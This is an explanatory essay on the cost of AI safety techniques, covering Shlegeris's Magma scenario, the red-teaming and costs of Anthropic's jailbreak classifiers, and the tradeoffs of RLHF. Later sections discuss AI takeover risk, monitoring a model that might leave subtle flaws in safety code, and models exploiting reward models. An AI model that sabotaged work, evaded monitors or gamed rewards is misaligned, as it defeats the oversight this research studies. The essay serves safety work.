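# The cost of safety techniques when a frontier AI developer decides whether to proceed

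## What a safety technique costs and when a developer decides whether to pay

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It can make a model safer by training it to behave differently, filtering the requests it receives, having a second model monitor its actions, or testing it for longer before release. Each of these takes money or time, or makes the model perform worse. Researchers call the extra cost of a safe AI system over an unsafe one the alignment tax (some write "safety tax"). The size of this tax matters most when a developer must decide whether to go ahead with a dangerous model while competitors are close behind.

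Suppose a developer has just trained a model that could help users carry out serious cyberattacks. An effective safeguard exists, but the company's engineers need five months to install it, which is too long when the nearest rival is three months behind. The developer can proceed without the safeguard, or it can wait, in which case the rival will have an equally capable model two months before the safeguard is in place and may release that model with no protection at all.

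Developers decide whether to start a training run and whether to let it continue, whether to use a model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, and whether to release it to customers. The burden of the same safeguard can differ greatly between these decisions. A method that changes the training itself has to be in place before the run, or the developer must repeat part of it. A slow or overcautious model annoys staff when it is used inside the company, but after release it can also drive customers to a competitor.

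### What the tax consists of

The "alignment tax" can include developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money, according to the entry on the subject at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality. The entry describes two extremes, and real cases probably fall somewhere in between. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system, so it has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the developer either deploys an unaligned one or gets no benefit from AI.

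Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had published *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* by January 2023. It divides the total into lost performance, development effort, and the calendar time between having a raw trained model and having one fit to deploy. For a go or no-go decision, it helps to divide the total further, into one-off research and integration, running cost, lost capability, delay, and extra work for other teams.

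One-off costs are often the easiest to bear. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought most of that cost would be about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If that still holds, one-off costs become a smaller share of the total as models become more expensive to train.

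Running costs recur with every use of the model. They include added computing power and the harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly refuses. Developers have published figures for a few safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks. Leike proposed measuring lost capability as the extra computing power the safer model needs to match the unsafe one. If the safer model has to produce two answers each time and keep the better one, this tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% (Leike wrote 40%, which counts the first answer as well). Extra computing power can't always make up for lost capability, because a model that refuses a legitimate request will often refuse it again however many times it tries.

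Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He conceded that the products differed in other ways, so the case is suggestive at most. He would accept a much higher tax on work inside a company. If automated safety research costs 1% of what the next model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

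A developer can also keep the average cost of safety down by applying expensive safeguards to only a few actions. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (June 2026), Ozzie Gooen argued that a safeguard that multiplies the cost of an action by 100 adds roughly 10% to the total if it is applied to one action in a thousand. The developer must then identify the dangerous actions, or arrange its work so that they pass through a narrow channel, much as companies restrict access to the bank account to a few employees. The approach depends entirely on this sorting, because a dangerous action misclassified as safe gets no extra protection.

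The cost in the opening example is delay, which earlier work can shorten considerably. Leike reported that the whole sequence of alignment training, from collecting prompts to human evaluation, took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, reusing data and code let the company get a pretty good model in three. He said this calculation has an important flaw, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and applying the old ones faster will not help.

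Extra work for other teams is harder to quantify, and outsiders easily overlook it. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, imagined ten employees who worry about catastrophic risk at a company that mostly does not. He supposed that they might have 3% of the company's computing power and that colleagues would roll back any measure that made their own work harder. Some commenters found this too hopeful. One argued that almost every useful measure affects other people's workflows and that the likely share of computing power was closer to 0.3%, but conceded that monitoring internal use after the fact might add only a little work for colleagues. Another wrote that safety techniques count only if they "actually get deployed in time".

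### Paying the tax or making it smaller

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* attributes the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularised it, and he distinguished trying to make developers and governments willing to pay the tax from trying to reduce it.

A single developer can be persuaded to adopt a safety technique, or, according to the entry on the EA Forum (a site of the effective altruism movement), a group of developers can coordinate to adopt it together. Coordination helps because a developer that adopts the technique alone may lose to one that does not. The reasons for adopting a precaution are often clearest after an accident. Before one, the danger that a faster rival gets there first is vivid, and the precaution may turn out to have been unnecessary.

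To reduce the tax, Christiano proposed that researchers either advance AI methods that are easier to align or find ways to align the methods developers already use. The aim is an aligned version whose extra cost developers will accept. On this view, a partial technique that developers adopt does more good than one that removes a danger completely but costs too much for any developer to use. Reducing the tax can also be combined with making developers more willing to accept it. If a developer will give up 5% of performance but a technique reduces performance by 8%, researchers could shrink the loss, the developer could accept a larger one, or both.

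### Magma's slack

Shlegeris described the decision from the developer's side in a 2023 talk in San Francisco. He imagined a company called Magma that is close to deploying AI powerful enough to transform the economy. If Magma holds its AI back, there is a large risk that another developer's AI systems cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its AI in whatever way gets the most out of it, the AI may seize power. Shlegeris called the first inaction risk and the second accident risk, and placed Magma's options on a spectrum between them.

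Magma has a reason to act because its AI could reduce the danger from others. It could speed up research on aligning later systems, find and fix computer security weaknesses before a hostile AI exploits them, or help governments enforce agreements about AI development. All of this assumes that Magma can trust the AI with the work, and Magma cannot be sure of that.

Magma's options here depend on how much slack it has. Shlegeris assumed that the race is not so tight that any inefficiency would make the company lose at once, so it has a surplus and must choose how to use it. It could use less capable models and spend more to get the same work out of them. It could train a model to imitate human answers instead of rewarding the answers people like best, which would reduce performance but remove an incentive to deceive its human judges. It could also run more tests, require the model to set out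 its reasoning legibly, or keep the model away from tasks where one bad action would be catastrophic. All of these options draw on the same surplus, so a technique that uses less of it leaves more for the others.

Shlegeris then sorted research by why one might expect it to help Magma. He called a technique "ready to go" if researchers had demonstrated that it works and it obviously applies, so that a developer that had to align a very powerful system today would simply use it. His example was OpenAI's work on training AI models to point out faults in the output of other models. He called other research "big if true", such as attempts to read a model's internal states. This research would be extremely valuable if it succeeded, but in his view a developer could not yet have used it for anything. He said that as of 2023 no technique had moved from "big if true" to "ready to go", and that he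 would be thrilled to see one do so.

His definition leaves out price and installation time, but both matter given the description of Magma's slack. A technique can be demonstrated successfully and have an obvious application, yet still cost more than the surplus or take longer to install than the lead lasts.

When Shlegeris published the transcript, he said he regretted the talk's tone. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10–20% if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years on such a plan, and called that totally unacceptable. He thought the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances, and he would have felt much safer if companies spread the automation of research over a decade instead of a single year. These reservations matter because techniques that require little from a developer can improve a bad situation, but someone who concentrates on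 them may stop asking how the developer got into it.

Shlegeris restated the model in June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It includes Christiano's two responses: better safety technology, which provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness, and a larger safety budget, meaning the most that a developer is willing and able to give up for safety. He wrote that the model fits best when a well-meaning developer is in a hurry, for example because it has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous to let that competitor catch up. He held that a larger budget is good in this case too. That seems doubtful if the developer correctly weighs the risk from its own model against the risk from its rivals, because it already gives up as much as it should for safety. Pressure to give up more would increase the risk from rivals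 by more than it reduced the risk from the developer's own model, a drawback that better safety technology doesn't have.

The model fits badly when a developer adopts safeguards to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer may then choose a measure that outsiders can easily understand and verify over a cheaper and more effective one, which weakens the link between a technique's value and its adoption. Shlegeris thought such cases were plausibly the more important ones, and said he had become more interested in pressing companies to accept larger costs. He still considered cost one important predictor of adoption.

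### Two tests of readiness

For the decisions that the model does fit, a technique that works is ready if its running cost, including any capability the developer loses, falls within the safety budget and its integration time falls within the time available. Integration time runs from the decision to use the technique until it works in the developer's own systems. The time available is at most the developer's lead, which is how long it could stand still before its nearest competitor caught up. One-off costs matter mainly through the integration time they add, since a rich company can pay for the engineers but cannot recover the time.

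The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a three-month lead and is willing to use all of it. It will also accept up to 10% more computing power on each use of its model. It can choose between a full review, in which a second model checks every action before it takes effect, and a request filter, a small program that blocks suspicious requests as they arrive.

| Invented case | Dangerous requests stopped | Running cost (limit 10%) | Integration time | Time available | Ready? |
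|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 95 in 100 | 8% | 5 months | 3 months | No |
| Request filter | 70 in 100 | 3% | 2 months | 3 months | Yes |
| Full review, after three months of earlier work | 95 in 100 | 8% | 2 months | 3 months | Yes |
| Full review, with a longer lead | 95 in 100 | 8% | 5 months | 6 months | Yes |

When it decides whether to proceed, the developer can use the filter but not the full review, even though the filter lets through six times as many dangerous requests. If it has engineers for both, it could go ahead with the filter after two months, add the review after five, and accept the higher risk in between. It could also conclude that 30 dangerous requests in 100 is too many and hold the model back. A technique that passes both tests is available to the developer, but it may not make the model safe enough to use. If no adequate technique exists, as some critics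 believe, passing the tests is of very little help in deciding whether to proceed.

Earlier research shortens the integration time. Engineers who have already built the review for a previous model need only two more months, and the lead stays the same. Research can also lower the running cost. If the review's running cost had been 20%, it would have failed the first test no matter how long the developer waited, unless somebody found a cheaper version or the company raised its limit.

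How long such research keeps its value depends on the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (October 2024) distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems like computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack. Fire-resistant materials are an example of the first kind, since they work in large buildings as well as small ones. Cotton-Barratt expected most technologies to involve both kinds, with the safety tax peaking at some level of capability. Three months of preparation on last year's model may save three months on a problem of the first kind but only a few weeks on one that resembles computer security.

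A longer lead gives a developer more time but doesn't change the safety technique itself. It may also let the developer accept a higher running cost, since customers can't switch to an equally good product. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents an economic model in which safety tends to be higher when one company has an overwhelming advantage than when rivals are evenly matched. In that model, an advantage means the ability to produce performance at a lower cost, which is related to a lead in time but not the same.

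Which test matters more depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished competition on performance, cost and date. In one scenario, the first sufficiently capable system improves itself very quickly and gives its owner a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argued that a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build, so the second test decides almost everything in this scenario. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually across several decades, the date hardly matters, and a small daily running cost could put a developer out of business.

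A developer that waits also loses some of its lead. In the invented case, if the company spends two months installing the filter and makes no other progress, it will be only one month ahead of a rival when it makes its next decision.

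## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a real counterpart to the request filter in the invented case. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users can often get around this with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A person without expertise who wanted to build a biological weapon would need accurate answers to a long series of questions, and could use a universal jailbreak to get them from Claude.

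Anthropic protected Claude with classifiers, separate AI models that score text for signs of danger. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores Claude's answer. If either score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through, and users can read the answer as Claude writes it.

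A lower threshold catches more dangerous exchanges but also raises the refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic has published this rate and how much extra computing power the safeguard uses for several versions of the system.

To train the first versions, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permitted explanations of school chemistry, for instance, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The team then used a language model without safety training to generate example requests and answers for each category. They translated and rephrased these examples, added simulated jailbreaks, and mixed in harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to flag them. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate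 new examples, which should shorten the integration time for later versions.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

For the first large test, the team built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding. It invited 405 people to try to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part over two months. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

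None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the team asked for only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the most successful participant got six answers across all attempts.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had set the thresholds to favor protection and had used classifiers as large as the model itself. Anthropic acknowledged in a blog post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that a system with these problems "might not be practical to deploy". The technique worked, but it is hard to imagine a commercial developer accepting the loss of nearly half its product's use.

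### The version of February 2025

Anthropic announced a cheaper version of its classifiers on 3 February 2025. It built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet. It also greatly lengthened the list of permitted content, added more varied training examples and changed the thresholds.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

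Part of the fall from 44% to 0.38 percentage points came from a narrower task, because the new classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. Better methods therefore account for most of the improvement, but a developer that wants to cover more dangers should expect to block more harmless requests. Refusals also rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so an average across all users is a poor measure of the effect on chemists.

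Making the classifiers smaller probably also reduced protection somewhat. In the team's experiments, larger classifiers were consistently harder to evade, although more training data also helped.

From 3 to 10 February, Anthropic let the public try to break a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who passed at least the first of eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the task. Four passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result is not directly comparable with the prototype's apparently better one, because the February participants had an automated grader that quickly told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. The four who passed all eight needed about 50 hours each on average, according to Anthropic's *AI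 Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic soon had to decide whether to rely on the classifiers in a product. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It also requires them if the company cannot show that a model is safely below that level of capability.

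Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did not need these protections, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. After the launch, Anthropic decided to install the protections on its next and most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be able to apply the protections before it had to, and that it expected to need practice with them.

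Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without having established whether the new model needed ASL-3. It explained that dangerous capabilities are hard to test for, and that models take longer to assess as they approach the threshold. Because the protections were already in place, Anthropic could release the model while the assessment continued. Otherwise, its rules would have required it to delay the release until it had either completed the assessment or installed the protections. Having a safeguard ready early can therefore prevent delays for testing as well as for installation.

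Anthropic could also change the rules. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. The change affected protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and did not alter the requirements for the classifiers.

The classifiers Anthropic had ready in May at first covered only biological weapons, a narrower scope than that of its research prototype. They were also smaller than those in the public test, and the company had set a lower target for false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied. In its own automated tests, the launch classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier red-teaming, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood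 thousands of hours of attempts. However, testing against a fixed set of old attacks is weaker than testing with people who can invent new ones.

Several other measures supported the classifiers. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched past traffic for jailbreaks that had got through, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report new ones. Customers with a legitimate need could use the model without the blocking once Anthropic had vetted them. After learning of a jailbreak, the company could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. In one experiment, this kind of retraining reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised wrongful refusals on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

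Anthropic described the added computing cost only as "moderate". It also introduced more than 100 new security controls with the launch, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the standard had anticipated. The company accepted some risk, expecting an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It rejected a stricter reading of its rules that would have required perfect protection, partly because of the "disproportionate costs". Anthropic evidently had a limit on what it would give up for safety, but it did not publish a figure.

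Anthropic has not estimated how long the work would have taken from scratch, so we can't tell exactly how much time the earlier research saved. The two-month prototype test alone would have taken up most of the three months between the launches, and the team then had to fix a system that refused 44% of traffic. It seems very unlikely that a company starting in late February could have had comparable classifiers by 22 May. It might have launched with cruder safeguards or delayed the launch.

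Installation also brought problems that a better classifier could not solve. During the prototype test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A developer whose classifiers are ready still needs time to find such errors.

### Reducing the computing cost to about 1%

By January 2026 Anthropic had a much cheaper system. The 2025 paper had presented the first classifiers as compatible with "deployment viability". Anthropic was more candid about their drawbacks in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, saying that they made the models more expensive to use and frustrated users more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) claimed "dramatically improved deployment viability" for the new version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

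The team first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it. The old output classifier scored an answer without seeing the request, and an answer can look harmless on its own but be dangerous in context. The change more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair.

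The team then added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute. It screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check, and the user may never notice. This arrangement, called a cascade, reduced compute use to 27.8% of the old system's.

The last large saving in computation came from reusing work that Claude already does. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a danger score. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, the team calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly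 21,000 times as many.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. By 2026, the team had improved the training and smoothed the probe's score across neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word was less likely to trigger it. The new probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

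In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. Whether the exchange is blocked then depends on a weighted average of both scores. The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues reported for each step. The third column is a conversion that assumes the old system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Approximate addition to the model's own computing | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
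|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then combined check | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last figure in the third column agrees with Anthropic's estimate that the new system would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction by comparing the new system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the old system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

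Anthropic's final system refuses 0.05% of queries, about 32% fewer than the 0.073% the team later measured for the old type of system on live traffic. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop because it compared the final system with an earlier figure of 0.38%. That figure came from a small sample in early 2025, from classifiers for chemical weapons, and was not statistically significant. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The later figures count every blocked query, including any that were dangerous, so they may slightly overstate the number of wrongful refusals. The final system blocks 500 queries in a million, compared with the 440,000 that the prototype would have blocked.

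The evidence that the final system protects against jailbreaks is good but weaker than it looks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above the rate measured for the old system. The final system is very probably at least as strong as the old one, and it certainly uses much less compute.

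The table also allows a rough estimate of how much extra computing Anthropic accepted in May 2025. If the final system adds 1% to Opus 4's computing and uses 3.5% as much as the old one, the old one would have added nearly 30%. An estimate based on Anthropic's prices is much lower. Anthropic charged customers five times as much for Opus 4 as for Sonnet, and if its own costs differed by the same factor, classifiers that added 23.7% to Sonnet's computing would have added only about 5% to Opus 4's. Both estimates depend on shaky assumptions, and the true figure could be anywhere between them.

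Anthropic adopted the classifiers on its most expensive model before the largest savings arrived, so those savings were not necessary for that adoption. They probably matter more for cheaper models, where a separate classifier of a given size raises the cost by a larger percentage. They also leave more of the safety budget for other measures, and may make adoption easier for developers who are less willing to pay than Anthropic.

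Other developers have reached similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for frontier models, and presents probes as a promising way to avoid the delay and computation they add. OpenAI also uses a cascade. Its fast first classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

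Anthropic must repeat some of the work for each new model, because a probe depends on the activations of the model it guards and has to be retrained. This training takes little compute, and the methods and much of the data carry over. Attackers also adapt, so defending against jailbreaks is more like computer security than like developing fire-resistant materials. Anthropic will have to keep renewing its defences, though early research has given it a faster way to do so.

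### Applying expensive checks to few actions

A cascade saves money because most traffic never reaches the expensive stage. Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* extends this reasoning to checks that cost far more than the original action. If an ordinary action costs 1 unit and a safeguarded one costs 100, safeguarding one action in 1,000 raises the total cost from 1,000 units to 1,099, an increase of 9.9%.

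The total rises in proportion to the share of actions that the developer must check, because each check adds 99 times the cost of an ordinary action:

| Share of actions checked | Added cost if a check makes an action 100 times as expensive |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 5.5% (the share Anthropic's probe escalates) | 545% |
| 10% | 990% |

Anthropic can escalate 5.5% of traffic because its second check uses little computing, perhaps 15% as much as the model's own answer, based on the figures above. If a developer allowed 10% extra computing for safety and escalated the same share of actions, each escalated action could use at most 2.8 times its usual computing. A safeguard that multiplied an action's computing by 100 could be applied to only about 0.1% of actions, so the first stage would need to identify dangerous actions far more precisely. Raising the first stage's threshold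 would reduce escalations, but it would also let more of the dangerous actions through.

Gooen acknowledged that risk might be spread too widely for the approach to work. He did not expect this, given a decent effort to contain the risk, but said he could be convinced otherwise. Weapons are a favourable case for the approach because the classifiers can screen for particular subjects and ignore almost everything else. Anthropic assumed that a dangerous user would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, on subjects that experts can list in advance.

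It is much less clear that this would work for a model with aims of its own. Such a model might do damage through routine work, perhaps by leaving a subtle flaw in the code for a safety experiment. The developer would have no list of forbidden subjects to start from and few confirmed examples to train on. Paying people to attack the system would be a poor substitute for testing how the model itself might evade it. Sharma and colleagues suggested that a new constitution could cover threats from misaligned models, but they tested their classifiers against human users who wanted information about weapons.

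Cascades and probes could still make it cheaper to monitor a model's own behaviour, if researchers learn what to look for. Such a probe would have the added difficulty of relying on activations from the model that the developer does not trust. Until researchers can reliably identify dangerous actions, a developer may have to check a large share of routine work. If checked work costs 100 times as much as unchecked work, checking even 1% would nearly double the developer's computing bill.

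## Training on human preferences, a safety technique that improved the product

Classifiers work outside a model and add to the cost of every answer. A developer can also train the model itself to behave better, which costs money once and doesn't change the computing needed for each word of an answer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF. He later called it a "basic solution" that would free researchers to work on harder alignment problems, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. RLHF is now a routine step in turning a raw language model into an assistant, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains.

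A raw model only continues text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 with RLHF, replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

### How the method works

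*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

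In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained too heavily on its scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted away from the version that imitated the contractors.

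### Larger models lost less

Anthropic first measured the alignment tax with a milder intervention than RLHF. Askell, Bai and colleagues placed a 4,600-word prompt before each request, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). They tested the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

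On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, presumably because it confused them, but it improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every model size. That drop may not mean much, since changing the format of the questions altered scores far more. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

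The following year, Anthropic tested RLHF itself in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and found "severe" alignment taxes in small models. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, models trained with RLHF did better than the originals when the prompt had no worked examples, and about as well when it included some. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. The team noted that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

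### The loss in InstructGPT and a partial remedy

OpenAI did find that RLHF lowered the scores of a large model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on several standard language tests. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests and training procedures, so the two results are compatible.

Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the last step. The algorithm then tried to increase the sum of three terms:

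reward score − β × drift from the imitating version + γ × log-probability of the original text

The weights β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. The third term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, which helps it keep what it learned before. Increasing β alone did not remove the losses, even when the team raised it to 100 times its usual value in experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

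The table gives the scores of the largest model when the prompt included a few worked examples. Each test has its own scale, with a maximum of 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
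| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy was less effective when the model was given no worked examples. The score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the remedy was incomplete. It also made the last step take twice as long.

Even so, the training took little computing. The last step used 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, and the imitation step used 4.9. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.) Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two steps together added about 1.8%. That figure leaves out the reward model, failed experiments and the contractors' pay, which helps to explain why Leike's rough guess for the whole development cost was higher, at 5–20%.

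### Why customers preferred the safer model

The contractors compared answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the request. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

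Leike said that customers with access to InstructGPT already preferred it, and about half of the traffic on OpenAI's API went through it before it became the default, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. OpenAI announced the change of default on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*.

Leike proposed measuring the tax in extra computing, and by that measure it was negative here. A customer who wanted GPT-3 to be as helpful as InstructGPT would have had to spend more on computing, and might not have succeeded however much they spent. Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that for most uses the tax had been "quite significantly negative", although standard tests didn't capture this. The developer lost some accuracy in translation and reading comprehension but got a product that people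 liked much better, so it had reason to accept the exchange even without a lead over its rivals or any concern about safety.

### Whether other techniques could spread the same way

One objection is that developers adopted a product feature, and that its success is weak evidence about techniques customers do not want. InstructGPT itself provides good evidence for this objection. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to put helpfulness first even when a request was harmful, and left refusals for later work. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be biased, the largest InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3, averaging 0.40 against 0.29 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. The negative tax therefore applies mostly to training models to follow instructions. Leike acknowledged that the preference figures did not count content restrictions, which could impose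 a tax of their own.

People disagree about how much RLHF mattered commercially. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method partly by arguing that it was not very important to companies' profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter on the post was baffled by this argument so soon after the success of ChatGPT, and thought RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. OpenAI's figures support the commenter somewhat, because about 73% of the time the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only to imitate answers. The figures don't show how many customers would have left over the difference. Another participant in the discussion thought the team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without the safety researchers.

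The objection seems right about techniques that only slow a model down or make it refuse more. No customer will ask for a second model to review every action before it takes effect. But researchers have some choice over what they develop, and can look for safety techniques that also make a model more useful. A developer will pay for such a technique whatever its safety budget, which helps get the technique ready for use. Cameron Berg's *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safe AI looks increasingly unlikely to require a large sacrifice. It cites a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities.

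RLHF also made it easier to add safety measures with less commercial appeal. Bai and colleagues used the same procedure to make a model helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests. A company that has already hired contractors and built the software for the first purpose needs far less time to start on the second. But the two aims conflict. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of judgement largely solved this, and the mixture caused fewer problems for larger models.

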